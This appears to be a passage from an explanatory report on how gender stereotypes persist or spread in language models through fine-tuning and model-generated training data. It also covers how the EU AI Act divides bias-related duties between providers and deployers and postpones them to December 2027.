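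In the image experiments, a learned association tended to survive fine-tuning on data that did not contradict it. This should apply to corrected associations as well as biased ones. Fine-tuning on film reviews, which contain little information about the gender of engineers, might therefore leave a correction in place, but hospital letters in which nearly every surgeon is "he" would probably undo it.

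### Training text written by another model

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, which gives stereotypes another way to spread. A model trained on stories in which 97% of nurses are women is likely to learn that proportion, whether people or another model wrote the stories. If the model writing the examples exaggerates real differences between occupations, as the models in *Generating the Modal Worker* did, the model trained on them would learn the exaggerated differences.

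There is little direct evidence on gender, but DistilBERT, which was trained partly to reproduce BERT's predictions, is a relevant case. On WinoBias, DistilBERT has a larger overall skew toward men than BERT but almost no stereotype, meaning that it lost most of BERT's gender distinctions between jobs. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could not represent those distinctions, so its size may explain the change better than its training on BERT's predictions does.

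Kazi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on CrowS-Pairs examples that another model, T5, had paraphrased. GPT-3.5 then chose the stereotyped answer to 51% of StereoSet's gender questions, compared with 41% after training on the original wording. The paraphrases may have contained T5's own bias or made the point of the examples less clear, but the training set was too small to tell.

Training a model on its own writing does not always increase its bias. In the study of learner errors, both fine-tuned versions of Llama learned from answers that Llama had written, and the version trained on clean prompts had slightly lower stereotype scores than the original. However, the researchers kept only correct answers and had already removed examples that mentioned gender. A company that trains a model on generated customer stories or reference letters without such checks would not have this protection,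 but it could add gender-swapped copies of the generated text.

### Who can act, and what EU law requires

The developer of a foundation model chooses the pre-training text and post-training examples, and is usually the only one who can compare the model before and after each stage. The maker of an application controls the fine-tuning data, the prompt and the answers the software allows. They can also test the finished product on its real task, which the developer cannot do for every future use.

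The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one in their work. Its strictest rules on bias cover high-risk systems, including software that filters job applications. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Deployers have duties such as human oversight.

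These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. The requirements on risk management, data governance and human oversight stay the same. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time.

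Under the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). An employer that prompts a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for checking it for bias, even though it has not changed the model's weights.

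Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties on bias, which already apply. They must keep technical documentation that covers, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data, and they must give information about the model to companies that build on it. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. The Act sets no limit on gender bias in a general-purpose model and does not require its developer to remove stereotypes. Until December 2027, a job applicant in the EU who suspects that a screening tool is gender-biased must rely mainly on existing equality and data protection law.
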